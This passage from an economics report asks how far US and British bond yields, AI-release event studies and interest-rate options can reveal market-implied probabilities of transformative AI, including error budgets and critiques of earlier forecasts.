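These estimates also provide little information about the most distant years. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by 0.97 points over the 75 days. Since the forward rate for years 5 to 10 fell by 0.63 points, the five-year yield must have fallen by roughly 1.3 points. So real rates for the next five years fell about twice as much as those for the following five. Andrews and Farboodi's results for faster releases also show the largest falls in near-term rates.

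#### Three days or three weeks?

Christensen and Rudebusch argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to react quickly, and that long windows pick up too much unrelated news. But a three-day window misses leaks and slow reactions. As Björkegren notes, Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025 because of a DeepSeek model that had come out a week earlier. A prediction market on the release date of GPT-5 started to move four days before the release. Yields fell in both long and short windows, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the window's length.

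Short windows don't remove all unrelated news either. Powell's speech falls inside the three-day window for ChatGPT. xAI released Grok 1 on 3 November 2023, the same day as a weak US jobs report. With only 26 releases, a few such coincidences could noticeably affect the results.

The four estimates of the expected real short rate also fell around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Since the lows of 2020 and 2021, they fell by an average of 0.23 points over three-day windows around these meetings, compared with 0.28 around AI releases. They rose by 0.23 points around news about the government's budget. Before 2020, almost all of the decline in long-term yields occurred around policy meetings, and Sebastian Hillenbrand suggested that investors use these meetings to revise their views about long-run rates. If so, investors might process news about AI at the meetings instead of on release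 days, but this can't explain how AI would have raised real rates. Real rates rose overall after 2020, but they kept falling around the meetings.

Christensen and Rudebusch warn that their results may reflect the short sample, imprecise estimates or the wrong choice of dates. Investors may also learn more about AI from company earnings, rumours and watching people use it than from the releases, and an event study can't detect beliefs that build gradually between its dates. The results are evidence against the idea that releases raised expected real rates, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole has lowered them.

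### Does AI news make US debt safer?

If AI speeds up growth, the US government will collect more tax and find its debts easier to pay. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that good news about AI should therefore lower Treasury yields. On this view, falling yields could mean that investors expect more growth.

The argument depends on tax revenue responding to growth much more than spending does. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect. Revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending responds less because Medicare spending depends mainly on how many people turn 65,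 and Social Security payments rise with prices, not wages, after a person retires.

Lustig, Kung and Paron treat government debt as a claim on future budget surpluses, excluding interest payments. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4% of its market value. If investors fully priced this in, yields on ordinary Treasuries would fall by about 70 basis points. Around 17 AI releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days. By their calculations, a release would cause a fall of that size if it raised expected annual growth by only about 0.01 points.

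The calculation already allows for real interest rates to rise with growth, roughly one for one in the long run. This only halves the gain in the value of the debt. So yields could fall even while expected real short rates rose, and anyone who interpreted the fall in yields as a fall in expected short rates would get the direction wrong.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The extra revenue helps bondholders only if Congress doesn't spend it or cut taxes, and tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO considers the fiscal argument plausible but points out that the argument ignores possible increases in transfer payments. These could be large if AI put many people out of work. The 70-basis-point figure isn't firm either, since the same article gives the fall as 101 basis points in its technical notes.

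The article divides those 101 basis points into 39 from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield. Christensen and Rudebusch's results fit only part of this. Over their 75 days, ten-year ordinary yields fell by 0.99 percentage points and ten-year TIPS yields by 0.97, so inflation compensation hardly changed. A lower term premium could explain about half of the fall in the real forward rate. But the models' estimates of expected real short rates also fell, which the fiscal argument doesn't predict unless the higher convenience yield lowers short rates on government debt.

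Andrews and Farboodi respond with evidence from credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI news made US debt safer, the cost of insuring it should fall. But the price of five-year swaps on US government debt mostly moved as it does around random dates, with some unusual changes early in the windows around faster releases. Five-year Treasury yields did fall over the same windows, so the swaps' short maturity doesn't explain the lack of movement.

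They also compare Treasuries with corporate bonds. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the faster releases. Instead, it narrowed slightly around those releases and widened around the slower ones. But this comparison is hard to interpret because AI news can also change the risk that companies default.

The swap evidence is a better test for TIPS than for ordinary Treasuries. Inflation can't erode what the government owes on indexed bonds, so a change in their safety should affect the cost of default insurance more clearly. But the market for that insurance is thin, and its prices might not reflect small changes in default risk. The fiscal argument may therefore explain some of the fall in ordinary yields, but there is little sign that lower default risk explains the fall in real yields.

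Other proposed explanations are that investors expect slower consumption growth, that they see extreme outcomes as less likely, that AI will enrich shareholders at the expense of the people whose saving determines bond yields, that newly rich households will save more, and that workers will save more because they fear losing their jobs.

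## How large a chance of transformative AI could bond prices conceal?

Bond prices could conceal roughly a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives 10 to 30 years from now, and a larger chance if it came late in that period or raised growth only moderately. They could hardly conceal near-certainty of explosive growth within fifteen years because, if such growth raises real rates, its effect on yields would be several times the likely measurement error.

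### An error budget

The table turns the errors from earlier sections into a range for the expected real short rate. Each entry is a typical error in percentage points, in either direction. The true error would be larger than this about a third of the time. The last column is for Britain, because the US has no bonds longer than thirty years.

| Source of error | Years 0–10 | Years 10–20 | Years 20–30 | Years 30–50 (Britain) |
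|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Liquidity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Term premium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Special demand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total if the errors are independent | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Total if they all go the same way | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The totals are this report's own estimates, and someone else could reasonably get figures a third higher or lower from the same evidence.

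The term premium matters most up to year 30. The four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use differ by about a percentage point for years 5 to 10, which suggests a typical error of half a point. There are no comparable estimates for later decades. Farmer and colleagues estimated a long-run premium of 1.4 to 1.8 points from a century of interest rates, while the theory for AI risk suggests a premium of zero or less. If the true premium is between 0 and 1.6 points, a guess at the midpoint could be wrong by up to 0.8 points.

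The liquidity row assumes an error of 0.2 points in the general level of the premium and 0.1 points in how it changes between maturities. The forward-rate formula magnifies the second error. For special demand, the US figures assume a shift of 0.1 points in the yield at the end of each window. The British figure assumes a shift of 0.4 points in the fifty-year yield, about two-thirds of the fall after September 2005.

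Curve-fitting errors are mostly unrelated to the other errors, and they partly cancel between neighbouring decades, because an error in the twenty-year yield moves the forward rates for years 10 to 20 and years 20 to 30 in opposite directions. It doesn't affect the forward rate for years 10 to 30, which doesn't use the twenty-year yield.

Errors in the term premium don't cancel in this way. A model in which shocks fade too quickly gets the premium wrong in the same direction in every later decade, so averaging over decades doesn't remove the error. In a panic, the term premium, the liquidity premium and the effect of special demand can all rise together, as when pension funds had to sell gilts in 2022. The bottom row is the better guide at such times. In calmer times, pension funds' demand lowers long yields while poor liquidity raises them, so these two errors partly offset each other.

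For years 10 to 30 as a whole, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points. Detecting AI's effect on real rates also requires knowing what they would be without it. Estimates of r-star range from about 0.75% to 1.7%, and some may already include an effect of AI. If we allow half a point for this uncertainty and treat it as independent of the other error, the typical error rises to about 0.9 points.

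### How much probability fits inside the error

By the ceiling derived earlier, a probability p of AI arriving in a window of h years can raise the forward rate by at most −ln(1 − p)/h. If the forward rate without AI is uncertain by u, any probability up to

p = 1 − e^(−h·u)

therefore stays within the error, however extreme AI's effects are. For a 20-year window and an error of one point, that is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%.

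Faster growth has a smaller effect than this ceiling, especially if it comes late in the window, so a higher probability can go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in year 20 and raises real rates from 2% to 15%. At the start of year 10, a dollar payable in year 30 is worth 67.0 cents if AI never comes. If AI does come, ten years at 2% and ten at 15% reduce this to e^(−1.7), or 18.3 cents. The average is

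0.8 × 67.0 + 0.2 × 18.3 = 57.3 cents,

which gives a forward rate of 2.8%. AI has added about 0.8 points, compared with a ceiling of 1.1, even though the expected short rate over the window has risen by 1.3. To raise the forward rate by a full point, the chance of AI would have to be 25%.

The next table repeats this calculation for other cases. It shows the largest probability of transformative AI consistent with the forward rate for years 10 to 30, assuming that real rates would be 2% without it and that investors want no risk premium for AI.

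| If AI arrives | Error of 0.5 points | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at any time in the window | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Real rates of 15% from year 10 | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Real rates of 15% from year 20 | 13% | 25% | 45% |
| Real rates of 15% from year 25 | 20% | 38% | 69% |
| Real rates of 5% from year 10 | 21% | 40% | 73% |

The middle column is closest to the typical error. Someone who wants to be about 95% sure of detecting AI should use the last column, because twice the typical error is nearly two points. Using the first column would require better estimates of the term premium than anyone has now.

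For years 30 to 50, the typical error is about 1.4 percentage points, including uncertainty about what rates would be without AI. Bond prices could therefore conceal a 25% chance of extinction in those years.

### What yields can rule out

Suppose investors saw a 90% chance that real rates would jump from 2% to 15% in year 10. The thirty-year real yield would be 8.0%, and the forward rate for years 10 to 20 would be 12.6%. If the possible jump were in year 15 instead, the thirty-year yield would be 6.9%. The actual thirty-year yield was about 3.2% in late November 2026. No combination of items in the error budget comes close to explaining such a gap.

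If the thirty-year yield would be 2% without AI, and AI accounts for all of the remaining 1.2 points, the chance that interest rates jump to 15% in year 15 is 35%. If the yield would otherwise be only 1%, which leaves almost no room for a term premium or a liquidity premium, the chance is 55%. Yields are therefore compatible with a fairly high probability of explosive growth by the early 2040s, though not with near-certainty.

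Yields are much less informative about moderate acceleration. In the simplest model, raising growth from 2% to 5% a year raises real rates by three points, say from 2% to 5%. A 90% chance of this from year 10 onwards would put the thirty-year yield at 3.7%, only half a point above its actual level. Halperin similarly argued in his March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center that 5% growth would be hard to read from interest rates, but that they rule out growth of 10% or 30% arriving soon.

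### The claims of 2023 and their critics

In their forum post, Chow and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how much various forecasts of transformative AI should raise the thirty-year real rate. The model assumes that transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in points |
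|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

These effects are close to the ceiling. The 45% row follows forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which imply a 63% chance of AI within thirty years. The ceiling for that probability is 3.3 points, and the model gives 3.1. For the same reason, the danger of the AI hardly affects the predicted rate. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

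By the same reasoning as in the error budget, the typical error for a thirty-year yield is about 0.8 points. Chow and colleagues therefore had good reason to conclude that markets rejected a 50% chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. They were also right that Cotra's forecasts didn't fit the yields of 2022. The thirty-year real rate was then 1.6%, and if markets had priced in those forecasts, the rate without AI would have had to be −1.5%. Yields have since doubled, so the same effect would now require a rate without AI of about 0.1%, which is low but far less implausible.

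These data could never have been used to test for a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Without AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points above the actual rate at the time. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences between scenarios. Those differences are enough to compare forecasts with each other, but comparing a forecast with the actual yield requires an accurate predicted rate, and the model's error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance.

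Bond prices also do little to settle the disagreement between AI researchers and economists over when human-level AI will arrive. In a survey by Anton Korinek and colleagues, cited by Chow and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected it before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. If the chance of arrival is the same every year from 2023, a median date of 2050 implies a chance of about 2.6% a year, and a median of 2070 about 1.5%. Even if AI meant certain extinction, yields under the two forecasts would differ by only 1.1 percentage points.

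The evidence from fifty-year bonds is weaker still. Chow and colleagues pointed out that Britain sold a fifty-year indexed bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. By March 2026, the fifty-year real yield was about four percentage points higher. If AI explained that whole rise, investors would have had to move from ruling out transformative AI to seeing at least an 85% chance of it within fifty years. Much of the rise came in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Demand from pension funds explains the very low yield of 2021 better than confidence that transformative AI would not arrive by 2071.

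#### Objections to the premise

Most critics question the link between AI and real rates rather than the measurement. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker argues that AI could make goods better as well as more plentiful. If a dollar will buy much better things in the future, people have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper itself lists some models in which faster growth lowers real yields or leaves them flat, including models with new kinds of goods.

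Uncertainty about growth can also hide much of the effect that expected AI growth would have on interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from technology companies' spending on AI that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. In their model, the riskless rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people save more in case growth is lower than expected. That rise is well within the error for any window beyond ten years. In the model of Chow and colleagues, adding a 20% chance that growth stops by 2053 lowers the effect of Cotra's forecasts from 3.1 points to 2.1.

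Two papers by Caleb Maresca show how much the predicted effect of AI on interest rates depends on the choice of model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls. The resulting competition for wealth raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives. The model in his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households and for risky assets. In that model, the riskless rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the effect on yields is small at every maturity. If that model is right, even near-certainty of transformative AI might not show up in bond prices.

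### Options on interest rates

Options could reveal a small chance of very high rates better than bonds can, because a bond's price hardly depends on whether rates in a future with transformative AI are high or extremely high. An interest-rate cap, for example, is an option that pays its owner whenever a short-term rate rises above an agreed level, called the strike, and pays more the higher the rate goes.

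The San Francisco Fed's *The Zero Lower Bound Remains a Medium-Term Risk* (2025) uses caps, futures and swaps to estimate a probability distribution for future nominal short rates. It fits a normal distribution and counts negative rates as zero. On 27 May 2025, the expected rate seven years ahead was about 4%, with a 9% chance that rates would be at zero. These figures imply a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The chance of a rate above 10% would then be about 2%, and of one above 15% about one in 8,000.

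The second figure is not strong evidence against explosive growth by 2032, because it follows from the choice of a normal distribution. Suppose rates usually vary around 3.6% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, but there is a 3% chance of a 17% rate. This distribution has the same average and overall spread as the fitted one.

Telling the two distributions apart requires the prices of options that pay only at very high rates. An option on $100 that pays the excess of the short rate over 10% in year seven has an expected payment of about 2.5 cents under the normal distribution and 21 cents under the other one. An eightfold difference in price would be easy to see if such options traded actively. However, the test works only for growth, because options, like bonds, are worthless after extinction. It also works best if AI arrives shortly before the option expires, since several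 years of very high rates would shrink the present value of the payment.

Even good option prices give probabilities adjusted for how much investors value money in each future. Suppose the true chance of AI is 10%. If a dollar is worth half as much to investors with AI as without it, because AI has made them rich, option prices will imply a chance of about 5%. If a dollar is worth 50% more with AI, they will imply about 14%. *Forward-Looking Estimates of Interest-Rate Distributions* (Wright, 2017) reviews methods for converting such probabilities into actual ones, but the San Francisco Fed does not adjust for risk.

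The direction of the adjustment is uncertain for AI. Wright (2016), in *Options-implied probability density functions for real interest rates*, used TIPS options, which began trading in 2009. He found that investors were very uncertain about real rates and valued money highly in scenarios where real rates were high. Option prices would then overstate the chance of high rates. The AI argument assumes the opposite, at least for growth, because people are rich when rates are high and so value extra money less. Wright's result comes from ordinary movements in real rates, so it may not apply to AI.

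Most interest-rate options also concern nominal rates, and a 17% nominal rate could reflect either explosive growth or runaway inflation. Options on inflation could help separate the two, but *How likely is an inflation disaster?* by Hilscher, Raviv and Reis shows that long-horizon probabilities from those options need adjustments for risk, for the horizon and for the lower real value of a payment after high inflation.

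The biggest limitation is the contracts' short horizon. The San Francisco Fed's estimates cover 2 to 10 years, and the charts on its *Interest Rate Probability Distributions* page, updated in October 2026, show three and seven years ahead. The options on TIPS that Wright studied expire much sooner. Options can therefore test claims about explosive growth by the mid-2030s, but these studies provide no evidence about years 10 to 30. Banks do quote options on swaps that start decades from now, but they are thinly traded.

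Short contracts can also miss large changes that come after they expire. In October 2020, when the ten-year Treasury yield was 0.79%, MSCI examined swap-rate options expiring in one year and found no strong evidence that investors thought a large rise was likely. In October 2022, a year after those options expired, the yield was above 4%.

### Other countries and narrower windows

If AI speeds up growth around the world, it should raise real rates in every country with open capital markets. The errors have partly local causes, such as British pension funds' demand for gilts, so averaging across countries should reduce them. With four countries and independent errors of one percentage point each, the error in the average would be half a point, and the chance of extinction in years 10 to 30 that bond prices could conceal would fall from 18% to 10%. But term premia tend to rise and fall together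 across countries. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average would be 0.8 points, and bond prices could conceal a 15% chance.

Subtracting one country's rate from another's removes the effect of AI along with the shared errors, so it doesn't help to isolate that effect. It does show how large the local errors and differences are. The forward rate for years 10 to 30 was about 3.2% in the US in May 2026 and 2.5% in Britain at the end of March. That 0.7-point gap is about as large as the effect of a 13% chance of extinction in those 20 years.

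Comparing neighbouring windows within one country is more promising if investors expect AI around a particular date. In the example of a 20% chance of arrival in year 20, the forward rate stays at 2% for years 10 to 20 and rises to 3.6% for years 20 to 30. This 1.6-point step is twice the effect on the two decades combined, and an error in the general level of real rates does not change it. However, an error of 0.1 points in the twenty-year yield changes the step by 0.4 points. There would be no step if investors thought AI equally likely to cause extinction in any year, because every forward rate would rise by the same amount.

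In May 2026, US forward rates stepped up by 1.1 points at year 10 but only 0.3 at year 20. By September, the step at year 10 had shrunk to 0.7.

Forward rates for years 10 to 30 rose by nearly a percentage point between 2024 and May 2026. For AI alone to explain that rise, investors' estimate of the chance of transformative AI arriving in those twenty years would have had to go from zero to at least 17%.
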